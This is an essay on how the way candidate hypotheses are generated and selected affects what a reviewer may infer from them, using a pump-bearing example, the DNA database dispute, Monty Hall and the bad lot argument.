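# Selection effects in sets of proposed hypotheses and plans

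## Candidates, the process that produces them, and the person who judges them

A selection effect is a distortion in what a sample appears to show, caused by the way someone collected it. The usual example is a poll that reaches only people who answer their telephones. Sets of hypotheses and plans are samples too. A grant panel, or a doctor reading a colleague's list of possible diagnoses, chooses among a few options that other people have drawn from a much larger stock, and seldom sees the rest. What the panel or the doctor can conclude depends partly on how those people selected the options. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether an idea's origin bears on its merits, and probability theory can be used to state their arguments exactly.

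Suppose the main bearing of a pump at a waterworks keeps failing. A committee receives a sheet with five possible explanations: the installers misaligned the shaft, dirt has got into the lubricant, the operators run the pump at too high a load, electric current leaks from the motor through the bearing, or vapour bubbles form at the inlet and shake the shaft. The committee can pay for only one repair, so it has to choose which explanation to act on.

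Each explanation is a *candidate*, meaning a hypothesis, plan or research direction that someone puts forward for judgement, and the five together are the *candidate set*. The *generator* is the engineer, profession or machine that came up with them, and it may well have produced more than five. The *selection rule* determines which of the generated candidates reach the *reviewer*, here the committee, who must use them to decide what to believe, fund or do. The rule need not be deliberate. It could simply be that the form had five lines and the engineer stopped when they were full.

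### Prior, posterior and the catch-all

Before anyone opens the pump, the committee has some opinion about how common each cause is. The probability it gives a candidate at this stage is the *prior*, and the probability it gives the same candidate after an inspection is the *posterior*. Bayes' theorem connects the two. Its odds form compares two hypotheses at a time:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

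The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if another is true. The second hypothesis can be the denial of the first.

Now a mechanic opens the bearing and finds evenly spaced grooves across the track the balls run on. Suppose leaking current usually leaves such grooves and the other listed causes seldom do. The numbers below are invented.

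| Explanation | Prior | Probability of grooves if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned shaft | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Dirty lubricant | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Excess load | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Leaking current | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| Vapour bubbles | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| None of these | 0.20 | unknown | unknown |

The prior odds of leaking current against a misaligned shaft were 1 to 3. The grooves are sixteen times as probable under leaking current as under a misaligned shaft (0.80 against 0.05), so the posterior odds are 16 to 3 in favour of leaking current. If one of the five candidates must be right, the posterior probability of leaking current is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products for all five, which is 0.080 / 0.125, or 64%.

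The last row is the *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the listed candidates is true. The committee can at least argue about its prior, but its likelihood is harder to estimate. The probability of grooves given some other cause is an average over all the other causes, weighted by how probable each one is, and nobody can work it out without listing them. A likelihood of 0.05 would lower the probability of leaking current from 64% to 59%. A likelihood of 0.50 would lower it to 36% and make the catch-all the most probable row, at 44%.

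The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats an incomplete list of hypotheses as normal. Doctors may not have identified every disease that a patient could have, and physicists may be unable even to formulate every possible theory of space-time. The likelihoods that a catch-all hypothesis needs can almost never be calculated. However, the entry notes that a posterior calculated as if the list were complete is always an upper bound on the true one. The 64% and the misaligned shaft's 12% were both calculated this way, so they can only come down. The committee may therefore discard a candidate that does badly within the list, but may not accept one just because it does well there.

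The 0.20 in the last row is a guess about how much the sheet's author missed. That guess is hard to make without some idea of how the author worked.

### Four ways for the sheet not to be random

Anyone would say that the five explanations are not a random assortment. This can mean at least four things, and the sheet is consistent with all of them.

An engineer with thirty years' experience of such pumps may have listened to this one running and written down the five causes she thought most likely. Her sheet is then *better than chance at finding the truth*, meaning that her sheets include the true cause more often than five causes picked at random would. If there are 200 possible causes, a random five would include the true cause one time in forty.

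Or a clerk copied the five candidates from the troubleshooting page of the pump's manual, which covers the shaft, the lubricant, the load, the power supply and the inlet, but not counterfeit spare parts or operators who switch the pump on and off too often. The sheet is then *confined to one region of the possibilities*. The true cause may be in that region, but if it isn't, the committee has what philosophers call a bad lot, a set of candidates that doesn't include the truth.

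An analyst could also have produced the same sheet from a log of past breakdowns. He takes the dates, temperatures and running hours of eleven failures and adjusts each explanation until it accounts for all eleven. These candidates are *fitted to known data*. He would have rewritten or dropped any that disagreed with the log, so their agreement with it was guaranteed before the committee saw them.

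Finally, the manufacturer may have written twenty explanations and sent five. Those five attribute the fault to the installers, the maintenance crew, the operators, the electricians or whoever laid out the pipework. The fifteen it left out included an undersized bearing and a bad casting. The manufacturer has then selected the explanations *for their effect on the reviewer*. This doesn't require bad faith, since a junior employee who knows that the committee dislikes expensive repairs might trim the list without much thought.

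The wording on the sheet and the grooves in the bearing are the same in all four stories. More than one story can be true at once, since an experienced engineer has habits and may also work for the manufacturer.

### Uniform guessing and blind guessing

"Random" is also ambiguous. It can mean *uniform*, where every possible candidate has the same chance of being proposed, as with slips drawn from a hat. Or it can mean *blind*, where the generator is equally likely to propose a candidate whether that candidate is true or false. In Bayes' theorem, a proposal from a blind generator has a likelihood ratio of 1.

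Drawing a slip from the hat is both uniform and blind. A supervisor who blames dirty lubricant for every breakdown in the plant is about as far from uniform as possible, but he is also blind, because he would blame the lubricant whatever was wrong with the pump. If dirty lubricant causes one in five such failures, as in the table, he is right one time in five, while a single slip from the hat is right one time in 200. The chance of drawing a correct slip depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. If sand, water and metal filings in the lubricant each had their own slip, the chance of drawing a lubricant slip would roughly triple. So a generator can do much better than uniform guessing without responding to the case at all.

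Charles Sanders Peirce, the American logician who named the step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it *abduction*, argued against the uniform picture. In *Science and Philosophy*, the seventh volume of his collected papers, he reckoned that a fantastic being could think up a trillion hypotheses for any phenomenon, so nobody could find the cause by pure chance. In a 1908 draft, *A Neglected Argument*, he put the odds against the right explanation of a given fact ever having occurred to anyone by luck at more than a fifty-digit number to one. He measured neither quantity, but he concluded that people have an instinct for guessing because their minds developed under the same laws of nature that they are trying to guess.

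Peirce wrote that on fundamental points, investigators have seldom had to try more than two or three hypotheses "made by clear genius" before finding the right one. He did not claim that good guesses are right more often than wrong, only that they are not many times more likely to be wrong. He also conceded that the instinct for guessing helps less as science advances. But his historical argument is weaker than he thought, because people are called geniuses largely for having guessed right, and histories of science rarely cover able people who tried many hypotheses without finding the right one.

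The young Peirce had rejected this idea. According to Paavola (2005), in *Peircean abduction*, he argued in 1883 that an inference is not valid in itself if it needs a special fit between mind and universe to make it good. Its conclusion is probable only given a suppressed premise about that fit. This seems right, and it also applies to the pump, since anyone who trusts a candidate because the engineer proposed it is adding a premise about the engineer.

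Paavola also separates several things that Peirce called instinct, and two of them show the difference between a generator that is not uniform and one that is not blind. One is an inherited or learned tendency to think along true lines about physics and other people's minds. A generator with that tendency has a good stock of guesses but could still be blind to the particular case. The other is guessing from clues that the guesser has not consciously noticed, which is a response to the case itself. Peirce's favourite example was the day he lined up the waiters on a boat and correctly picked out the one who had stolen his watch, though he could give no reason for the choice. A single success that someone remembers and retells is poor evidence, but Peirce's experiment with the psychologist Joseph Jastrow is better. They changed the pressure on a subject's finger very slightly, changed it back,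 and made the subject say whether the middle pressure had been greater or less. Subjects reported perceiving no difference in nearly a thousand cases, and about three in five of their answers in those cases were correct, though Peirce gave these figures from memory some twenty-five years later. If the errors fell evenly in both directions, each of those "pure guesses" had a likelihood ratio of 3 to 2.

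In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by "blind variation and selective retention", in which people produce many variants and keep the few that serve. *Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, a gloss reprinted by the International Society for the Systems Sciences, defines variation as blind when its source has no connection with the conditions that favour keeping a variant. This definition does not require variants to be equally likely. Simonton's *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* suggests that the long quarrel over Campbell's theory may come from a failure on both sides to define "blind" and "creative". It describes each idea by its initial probability of being generated, its eventual usefulness, and how much the thinker knew beforehand about that usefulness. An idea can therefore be very likely to occur to someone who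 has no prior knowledge of whether it will be useful.

Peirce and Campbell disagree less than they seem to. Peirce compared guessing in science to variation in Darwin's theory, but did not believe that either was a matter of luck. Principia Cybernetica's *The Principle of Blind Variation* offers a reply from Campbell's followers. It accepts that a person with a practical problem expects some things to work and others not to, but holds that this expectation is what remains in memory from earlier trial and error. On this account, the engineer's good guesses are old blind guesses that survived. This is a postulate about where all such knowledge comes from. It does not change the committee's position, because the engineer's guesses about this pump are good whether or not the postulate is true.

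Campbell's blindness is relative to whatever decides which variants survive, and that need not be truth. If the committee keeps explanations that are cheap to act on, a manufacturer who anticipates this is not blind in Campbell's sense, even though he may not know what is wrong with the pump. Gabora (2013) rejects Campbell's theory as an account of creativity, using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* as an example. Each sketch changed the standard by which he judged the next, so he was not choosing among a batch of rivals. Five explanations on a sheet may likewise be one person's successive revisions of a single idea, in which case they amount to far fewer than five separate attempts at the truth.

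### Discovery and justification

A long tradition holds that the origin of an idea has nothing to do with its merits, which would make attention to origins wasted effort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Bacon and Newton described methods that were supposed to both produce knowledge and justify it. Newton thought a proposition was more secure if one had deduced it from the phenomena than if one had only tested its consequences. Huygens instead judged a proposition by comparing its consequences with what people observed. As his approach spread in the nineteenth century, people came to see having an idea and validating it as separate activities. In 1840, William Whewell called a new idea a "happy thought" that no rule can produce and whose origin nobody can trace, although he added that such thoughts come only to a prepared mind.

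According to Aufrecht's *Values in Science* (2010), the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" come from Hans Reichenbach, who introduced them in 1938. He wanted to separate the way scientists really arrive at a theory from its "rational reconstruction", a tidied version that a logician can hold to logical standards. Later writers mostly use the terms more simply, the first for thinking of a theory and the second for determining how well the evidence supports it. Karl Popper made this simpler distinction sharply. He wrote that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge", which deals only with whether a statement can be justified and tested.

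The philosopher Jarrett Leplin probably gives the best defence of the division. He argues that its purpose is to keep the theory of knowledge normative. On his reading, even a description of how people actually scrutinise and judge ideas belongs with discovery, and the other side covers only the approval an idea is entitled to, whether or not anybody grants it. The committee's minutes and final vote would then belong with discovery, along with the engineer's hunch, because they are all facts about what some people thought.

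In the pump example, the grooves support leaking current over a misaligned shaft by a factor of sixteen, whether the engineer, the clerk, the analyst or the manufacturer wrote the sheet. If the division is right and a hypothesis's origin is irrelevant to its justification, the committee can remove the author's name from the sheet without losing any information it needs.

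## When the origin of a hypothesis is evidence about it

The argument for removing the author's name has two premises: how well evidence supports a hypothesis depends only on the hypothesis and the evidence, and the origin of the hypothesis is not part of that evidence. The conclusion is that the origin cannot affect the support, and that anyone who judges a hypothesis by its origin commits what logic textbooks call the *genetic fallacy*.

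The stock example of the genetic fallacy concerns tobacco. According to *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and German scientists were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry quickly brought up the Nazi precedent. Who banned smoking first has no bearing on whether smoke harms bystanders.

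Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, links the genetic fallacy to Reichenbach's distinction between the contexts of discovery and justification. On the traditional view, the fallacy results from confusing the two. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that some textbooks count any judgement of an idea by its origin as a fallacy and others count only rejections, although the usual explanation, that origins are irrelevant, would also rule out praising an idea for its source.

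### Testing the premises

The first premise holds up. A likelihood ratio contains nothing except the competing hypotheses and the observation.

People often defend the second premise by pointing out, correctly, that the cause of a belief can't make it true. In Klement's illustration, the cat is either on the mat or not, whether a priest or a convict believes it, and whether the belief came from looking or from a blow to the head. But evidence doesn't make hypotheses true either. The grooves in the pump's bearing didn't cause the current to leak. They are evidence of a leak because leaking current tends to produce them, and a report from someone who has looked at the mat is evidence for the same reason.

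The second premise also depends on a narrow sense of "evidence". If the evidence is only the grooves, it doesn't include who wrote the sheet. But in deciding what to believe, the committee should use everything relevant that it knows, a rule philosophers call the *requirement of total evidence*. Klement imagines seeing a man in a business suit walk into a convenience store and inferring that he will buy something. Once we learn that the man is also wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol, the inference is no longer any good, even though most men in suits who enter such stores do buy something.

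So the argument fails unless a hypothesis's origin has no bearing on its truth, and whether it does is a factual question about the generator. Leplin separates the two contexts on the grounds that the theory of knowledge is normative, but this doesn't make the argument work. The engineer's record is a fact about a person, but what the committee ought to believe given that record is a normative question. The textbook chapter *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) describes the fault more carefully, as drawing a conclusion from origin *alone*.

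### The likelihood ratio of being proposed

Let E be everything relevant that the reviewer already knows, and suppose the reviewer then learns that a generator has proposed hypothesis H. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of H is P(H | E) × P(proposed | H, E) / P(proposed | E). The new probability of not-H has the same form and the same denominator. Dividing the first by the second cancels the denominator and leaves:

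odds on H after the proposal = odds on H given E × P(proposed | H, E) / P(proposed | not-H, E)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of being proposed. A hypothesis's origin is irrelevant exactly when this fraction is 1, meaning the generator is blind, unless E has already settled whether the hypothesis is true.

Before anyone opened the pump, leaking current had a prior probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose an experienced engineer would propose it with probability 0.6 if it were the cause and 0.1 if it weren't. These figures are made up, and in practice they would have to come from something like her past record. Her proposal multiplies the odds by 6, to 6 to 9, which raises the probability to 40%. A lawyer for the bearing's manufacturer, who needs some cause outside the bearing, would name leaking current either way, so his proposal multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability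 stays at 10%.

Now take a contractor who fits insulated bearings and charges by the visit. If leaking current is the cause, one visit ends the job, and if it isn't, the pump fails again and he comes back. Say he proposes it with probability 0.2 when it is true and 0.5 when it is false. His factor is 0.4, and his proposal lowers the probability to about 4%. Dishonesty alone would not do this. The contractor has to know enough about the pump to steer away from the truth, and a liar who knows nothing about it has a factor of 1, like the lawyer. (A contractor who expects the committee to discount his word might behave differently again.)

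The E in the formula prevents double counting. If the engineer names leaking current after seeing the same grooves as the committee, she is probably inferring it from them and would name it whether or not it was the cause. Her factor is then close to 1. If she named it before the mechanic opened the bearing, her opinion adds to the evidence from the grooves. If we treat the list as complete, it raises the odds from 16:9 to 96:9, and the probability from 64% to 91%. The committee therefore needs to know when she wrote the sheet as well as who she is.

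Klement reaches similar conclusions without the formula. He accepts that a belief is probably true if a reliable process produced it, and probably false if an "anti-reliable" process did, meaning one that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. He thinks anti-reliable processes are rare. If a belief came from a merely unreliable process, such as consulting a toy that gives random answers, its origin is no evidence either way. He gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control because her constituents would not elect her otherwise. It would be a mistake to infer from this that her position is wrong.

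However, a generator can be wrong most of the time and still raise the odds of everything it proposes. If the engineer proposes a cause with a prior of 1 in 100, and her factor is 6, its probability rises to just under 6%. Most of her proposals of that kind will be false, so by Klement's definition she is anti-reliable about such causes. A reviewer who only counted her failures would conclude that her proposing a cause was no evidence for it, or even evidence against it. The reviewer should instead compare the cause's probability with her proposal to its probability without it.

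The formula also explains why describing a belief's origin can be a fair criticism of it. Klement considers the argument that people's moral intuitions agree so widely because people have detected objective moral truths. A critic may reply that upbringing or biology would have given them the same intuitions anyway. The critic is arguing that P(belief | not-H) is close to P(belief | H). If the critic is right, the intuitions stop being evidence for moral truths, but they don't become evidence against them.

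Ignoring where a hypothesis came from still has some merit. People tend to trust titles too much and people they dislike too little, and a committee that credits an engineer with a factor of 6 when she deserves 1 will give leaking current four times the probability it should. A reviewer with no idea what the factor is may do better to use 1, but that is no reason to discard what a reviewer does know about the generator.

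### Evidence that screens off the origin

One piece of evidence *screens off* another when, once the first is known, the second no longer changes the probability. For example, before anyone has read a mathematical proof, whether its author is a professor or a crank matters a great deal. Once someone has correctly checked every line, the theorem is certain, so the author's reputation no longer changes its probability. Evidence can also screen off a hypothesis's origin without making the hypothesis certain, if it includes whatever the generator was responding to. The grooves screened off the engineer who had looked only at the grooves in this way.

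"Correctly checked every line" is a hard condition to meet. Klement imagines finishing an intricate proof of a surprising theorem and wondering whether the proof is correct. He reassures himself that he rarely makes mistakes in proofs, which is an argument from origin. If someone reminds him that he wrote this one under stress or pressure to publish, he has less reason to be reassured. Proofs that a computer has verified step by step, including those written by AI systems, come closest to meeting the condition.

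Most reviewers have weaker checks. Suppose the committee can afford a test that every true explanation passes, but that one false explanation in twenty also passes. If leaking current passes, its odds rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%. The probability is 93% if the engineer proposed it and 47% if the contractor did. If only one false explanation in a million could pass the test, even the contractor's candidate would be practically certain. These figures assume that a false explanation is equally likely to pass whoever proposed it. A committee that can pay for one repair and a grant panel that has to fund an experiment before anyone knows the result can't test until they are certain, so the origin of a proposal still matters somewhat to both.

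### The Monty Hall problem

A selection rule can affect what an observation means even when everyone agrees on what was observed. The best-known example is the Monty Hall problem, named after the American game-show host. One of three doors hides a prize, and the other two hide goats. A contestant chooses door 1. The host opens door 3, revealing a goat, and offers the contestant a switch to door 2.

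The contestant's best choice depends on how the host came to open that door. The table gives the probability that he opens door 3 and reveals a goat under each of four possible rules. That probability is always zero if the prize is behind door 3. Each door starts with a one-in-three chance of hiding the prize.

| The host's rule | If the prize is behind door 1 | If the prize is behind door 2 | Resulting probability of door 2 |
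|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat behind an unchosen door, tossing a coin if he has two | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Opens either unchosen door at random, and might have revealed the prize | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always reveals a goat, behind the highest-numbered unchosen door he can | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Opens a door only if the contestant has chosen the prize, tossing a coin between the other two | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

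The contestant sees the same goat behind the same door under every rule. Under the first rule, which is the usual version of the puzzle, the contestant should switch, but under the fourth, switching always loses.

An engineer who reports that she has ruled out dirty lubricant is in a similar position to the host. If she picked a cause to test at random, ruling it out raises the probability of each remaining cause by the same factor. If she favours a misaligned shaft and would always have found some other cause to rule out, then ruling out dirty lubricant raises the probability of a misaligned shaft little or not at all. The committee can't tell from the test result how she chose which cause to test.

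### The DNA database dispute

In the 1990s, statisticians and lawyers argued over what to tell a jury about the strength of a DNA match that police found by searching a database. A DNA profile records measurements at a few variable places in a person's DNA, and its *random match probability* is the chance that an arbitrary person would have the same profile as the sample from a crime scene. *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence* (Donnelly and Friedman, 1999) distinguishes two ways for the police to find a match. In a confirmation case, other evidence leads them to a suspect and they test him. In a trawl case, they have no suspect, so they search a database of stored profiles and find one that matches.

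Two reports from the US National Research Council urged caution about trawls. The first, in 1992, warned that an investigator who "fishes through the databank" is trying out many hypotheses. If one person in 10,000 has a profile, the chance of finding it by luck in a databank of 1,000 people is about 10%. The report therefore proposed that prosecutors use the first match only as a reason for further testing, and present in court only the results from places on the DNA that the search had not used. *Statistical Issues*, a chapter of the second report (1996), compares a trawl to tossing twenty coins repeatedly. All twenty will land heads only about once in a million attempts, but anyone who keeps trying will see it eventually. The chapter recommends multiplying the match probability by the number of profiles searched.

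Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, argued that this was a mistake and that a trawl makes the evidence slightly *stronger*. For example, suppose 1,000,000 people could have left the sample, each equally likely before the search, and the random match probability is one in a million. The police search 10,000 profiles and exactly one matches. This example ignores laboratory errors and relatives.

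If the matching man is the source, he was certain to match. The other 9,999 people in the database are ruled out because they didn't match, which leaves 990,000 untested people. If one of them is the source, the man's match was a one-in-a-million coincidence. The other 9,999 were equally likely not to match whether the source is the man or an untested person, so their results don't affect the odds between the two. The odds that the man is the source are therefore 1 to 990,000 × 0.000001, or 1 to 0.99, a probability of 50.3%.

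If the police had picked the same man at random and tested nobody else, 999,999 people would be untested, so the odds would be 1 to 0.999999, or almost exactly 50%. The search helped the prosecution by eliminating 9,999 rivals. With a database of 500,000, the odds would be 1 to 0.5, or 67%. Balding and Donnelly consider the extreme case of a database of everyone on earth, where a single match would identify the source for certain. Under the multiplication rule, that match would be worthless because a search of everyone was bound to find one.

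The people who multiplied were answering a different question. In the example, 10,000 times one in a million is 1%, which is roughly how often a search of this size would produce a match if the source were *not* in the database. People who run databases can use this figure to estimate how many false leads they will generate. The second report also had a likelihood-ratio version, which the Copenhagen statistician Anders Stockmarr developed at length in 1999. In this version, the hypothesis is that *somebody in the database* is the source, and a single match supports it by a factor of only 100, which is one million divided by 10,000.

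Donnelly and Friedman accept this calculation but say it answers the wrong question. The prior odds that somebody in the database is the source are 10,000 to 990,000, or 1 to 99. Multiplying by 100 gives 100 to 99, which is again 1 to 0.99. The two methods must agree, because once only one person in the database matches, "somebody in the database is the source" and "this man is the source" are equivalent. One method multiplies a low prior by a large factor, and the other multiplies a higher prior by a smaller factor. A juror who mixes the methods, applying the factor of 100 to this man's own prior odds of about one in a million, will wrongly arrive at 1 to 10,000.

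Stockmarr's defenders could reply that nobody had any reason to ask about this man until the search picked him out, so only the hypothesis about the database existed beforehand. Donnelly and Friedman answer that he was always a possible source, like everyone else who had not been eliminated, and that his very low prior already accounts for the lack of suspicion. This seems right, and the alternative has strange consequences. If the database holds more people than one would have to search, on average, to find a match, the divided ratio falls below 1, and the man who matches could claim that the match helps to clear him. Balding and Donnelly add the case of a suspect whom the police already have good reason to test. If searching weakened a match, his lawyer could insist on a search of every available database and then argue that finding nobody else had damaged the prosecution's case.

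Later accounts sometimes confuse the positions. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) attributes to Stockmarr the argument that searching inflates the probability of coincidental matches. Donnelly and Friedman report that he explicitly rejected that argument, and the abstract of *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* describes both sides as using likelihood ratios. *Forensic identification* (2012) says much of the confusion arises because several different questions each have their own likelihood ratio. These questions include whether the criminal is in the database, whether a particular matching person is the criminal, and how often a unique match, whoever it turns out to be, identifies the right person.

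Suspects from trawls are still usually less likely to be guilty than other suspects, because there may be little else against them. Donnelly and Friedman cite an English rape case, *Regina v. Adams*, in which the DNA match was almost all the prosecution had. The victim did not pick Adams out of a line-up, and she said he looked to be in his forties, while her attacker was in his early twenties. Adams's girlfriend gave him an alibi. Donnelly and Friedman also warn that a match can bias the evidence police gather afterwards, since detectives and witnesses who know about it may see what they expect to see. The origin of the suspicion therefore affects the strength of the case as a whole, but it does not weaken the DNA match itself.

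A reviewer of scientific hypotheses can't apply this result unchanged. The lecture slides *Interpretation of DNA evidence as a paradigm for speaker recognition* note that a DNA trawl differs from a trawl through hypotheses because we know in advance that one of the possible culprits is guilty. The DNA case also has a catch-all of known size, 990,000 people, and the coincidence is equally improbable whichever of them is guilty. The committee with the pump has no such figure for the causes missing from its sheet.

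### Privileging the hypothesis

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the name "privileging the hypothesis" for the opposite kind of case, in which somebody singles out a candidate without having tested anything. In his essay *Privileging the Hypothesis*, police in a town of a million people are investigating a murder with no clues, and a detective suggests considering Mortimer Snodgrass because he could have done it. If the detective drew the name from a hat, his factor is 1 and Snodgrass still has a one-in-a-million chance of being the murderer. But the police are now thinking about him, and Yudkowsky argues that when there are many possibilities, getting people to consider one of them is more than half of what it takes to persuade them of it.

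He then has three detectives each name a personal enemy, one with brown hair, one with black hair and one with blonde hair. A witness reports that the person leaving the scene had brown hair. The police treat the three arbitrary names as a complete list of suspects, so they conclude that it was Snodgrass, the one with brown hair. If a third of the town has brown hair, the report raises his probability only to about three in a million.

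Yudkowsky measures the missing evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. If a diamond is in one of a billion boxes, narrowing them to ten takes about 27 bits, and it takes only four more to have a better than even chance of picking the right one. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to choose the candidates, before anyone compares them. The man in the DNA example had a prior as low as Snodgrass's, but a one-in-a-million match is worth about 20 bits, enough to raise a one-in-a-million prior to even odds. The police also applied the test in the same way to 10,000 people.

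The charge of privileging a hypothesis is fair when the proposer has no evidence favouring this candidate over many equally plausible others, and the reviewer treats it as a serious contender anyway. It is unfair if the proposer has such evidence, and Yudkowsky allows that a detective might have heard a rumour from an informant that he couldn't use in court. One reader objected that the police commit no fallacy by paying attention, because people normally mention a possibility for a reason and listeners rely on that. This is true of most detectives, who are much more likely to name a person if he is guilty than if he is innocent, but it doesn't justify the attention when the police know that the name was picked at random. Looking briefly at an improbable candidate is also reasonable when checking it takes almost no effort, as long as nobody treats the decision to check it as a sign that it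 is probably true.

The charge of privileging a hypothesis is hardest to judge when people disagree about the prior. Yudkowsky's main target was the single-world view of quantum mechanics, in which a "collapse" removes the other possible outcomes. He thinks it gets attention through historical accident and has no evidence in its favour. Some of his readers replied that there were only a few serious interpretations, or that he was privileging his preferred one over others he had not mentioned. The charge is fair if there are a trillion equally good alternatives, but if there are four or five, physicists need very little evidence to justify discussing any of them.

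## Sets of candidates that leave out the truth

If physicists have five interpretations of quantum mechanics and the correct one is a sixth that nobody has thought of, no comparison of the five will find it. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used this kind of possibility to argue against *inference to the best explanation*, the practice of comparing the available explanations of some evidence and concluding that the best one is true.

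### The bad lot argument

Van Fraassen's argument runs as follows:

1. Inference to the best explanation ranks only the available hypotheses, the ones somebody has already proposed.
2. The top-ranked hypothesis is more likely true than false only if the truth is more likely than not to be among them.
3. The ranking gives no reason to think that the truth is among them, since a set of falsehoods also has a best member.
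4. So the ranking alone can't justify believing the top-ranked hypothesis.

In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén adapts one of van Fraassen's examples. A man hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and his cheese disappears. He thinks of three explanations: somebody is playing an elaborate prank, he is hallucinating and losing his memory at the same time, or the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but it is very improbable, and the likely explanation, a mouse, hasn't occurred to him.

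Suppose a candidate has 90% of the probability within a set, and the set has a 40% chance of containing the truth. The candidate's probability is then 0.90 × 0.40, or 36%. Its listed rivals together have 4%, so it is much more likely than any of them but still probably false. More evidence about which listed candidate is best could raise its probability to at most 40%. If it keeps 90% of the set's probability, it is more likely true than false only when the set has more than about a 56% chance of containing the truth.

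The chance that the set contains the truth has to be the chance *after* the evidence is in. In the pump example, if unlisted causes would leave grooves half the time, the grooves lower the chance that the true cause is on the sheet from 80% to 56%, and the chance that it is leaking current falls to 36%. An observation that favors one candidate over the others on a list can also make it more likely that they are all wrong.

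Van Fraassen claims that something besides the ranking must show that the truth is probably in the set. He doesn't claim that the best available explanation is usually false. Peirce's instinct for guessing would show this if people had a strong enough one. Davey writes in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* that van Fraassen considered whether human inquirers have this kind of privilege and found little reason to think they do. Davey adds that even if inquirers usually do think of the truth, anyone who relies on this needs a reason to believe that the present case is typical.

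### Replies from Lipton and Schupbach

Peter Lipton, an influential defender of inference to the best explanation, made two replies. One was that a reviewer can always guarantee that a set contains the truth by pairing a hypothesis with its denial. Dellsén answers that a denial usually explains nothing. If a householder finds the lock broken and the furniture overturned, a burglary would explain the mess, but saying there was no burglary leaves open what happened instead. Almost any explanation would do better than its denial, so doing better is little reason to believe it. The denial of leaking current also includes the catch-all, so the committee can't calculate its likelihood.

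Lipton's other, more interesting reply starts from van Fraassen's concession that scientists can reliably rank the hypotheses they have. Ranking depends on background theories. The committee can't rank leaking current above a misaligned shaft unless it knows what electric current does to steel. If scientists' background theories were badly wrong, their rankings would be too, so scientists who rank reliably must have background theories that are roughly true. Lipton argues that scientists arrived at those theories by proposing and ranking hypotheses too, so they must be good at proposing true hypotheses as well as at ranking the ones they have.

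Dellsén thinks this argument switches between two meanings of "reliable". In the first sense, a reliable ranker ranks hypotheses by how well the total evidence supports them. Scientists may well do this, but they could do it with false background theories, because evidence can be misleading. In the second sense, a reliable ranker ranks hypotheses by how close they are to the truth. This requires good background theories, but scientists have access to the truth only through the evidence. When Alfred Wegener proposed early in the twentieth century that the continents drift, the evidence arguably favoured fixed continents, partly because it indicated that continents could not move as fast as his theory predicted. Geologists who ranked his theory lower before the balance of evidence shifted in the 1950s or 1960s were reliable in the first sense but not the second.

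A weaker version of Lipton's reply survives. A community with a great deal of accurate background knowledge must have proposed many truths, and this record is some evidence about its other proposals. But the record may not extend to the case at hand. The committee can interpret the grooves only because generations of engineers were right about electricity and steel, and their success is poor evidence that whoever wrote this sheet thought of an undersized bearing.

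Jonah Schupbach argued in 2014 that van Fraassen's objection is misdirected, because no form of inference can guarantee the quality of what people put into it. A valid deduction from false premises can lead to a false conclusion, but the fault is in the premises. On this view, a person who infers the best of a bad lot has applied a good form of inference to poor hypotheses.

Dellsén replies that the hypotheses in a bad lot are not premises. The premise is that the prank is the best explanation the man has thought of, and this is true. The man therefore goes from true premises to an improbable conclusion, which can't happen in a valid deduction. Schupbach sometimes seems to judge the inference on the assumption that at least one of the listed hypotheses is true, but Dellsén shows that this standard is too generous. Suppose a source has proposed ten hypotheses and tests have refuted nine. If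 we assume that at least one of the ten is true, we can safely infer the tenth. Without that assumption, we would be trusting a source whose nine other hypotheses were all false.

A defender of inference to the best explanation would concede van Fraassen's point by saying that people make the inference only when they already believe the missing premise, that the truth is among the candidates. People may well reason this way, but they still need grounds for that belief.

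Dellsén's own solution is to weaken the conclusion. He suggests, partly following Peirce, that the best available explanation should become a *working hypothesis*, which people use to organise further investigation without yet believing it. This suits a committee that has to choose a repair. Even at a probability of 36%, leaking current may be the best cause to act on, and insulating the bearing may be worth the money. But the committee should keep monitoring the pump afterwards, which it would have little reason to do if it believed it had found the cause.

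### Knowing enough about the alternatives

Other philosophers keep belief as the conclusion but tighten the conditions for reaching it. Alan Musgrave proposed that an explanation must be good enough as well as best, though Dellsén complains that nobody has said what "good enough" means. Davey's example suggests that a minimum standard wouldn't solve the problem. Someone on bad terms with one of his two roommates finds a mess in the kitchen and blames that roommate. The explanation is plausible, since anyone sometimes leaves a mess, and it is the only one he has thought of in his anger. But the other roommate is just as likely to have done it. Requiring seven candidates instead of one would not help if the seven left out the other roommate.

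Davey calls this an *easy* bad lot, because the person could have found the missing candidate with a little care. He would exclude such cases by widening the comparison to every explanation that is *easily available*, including any the person could find by calming down, asking a knowledgeable friend or opening a textbook. The person doesn't have to list them all, but does need a justified belief that none of them is better than the chosen explanation.

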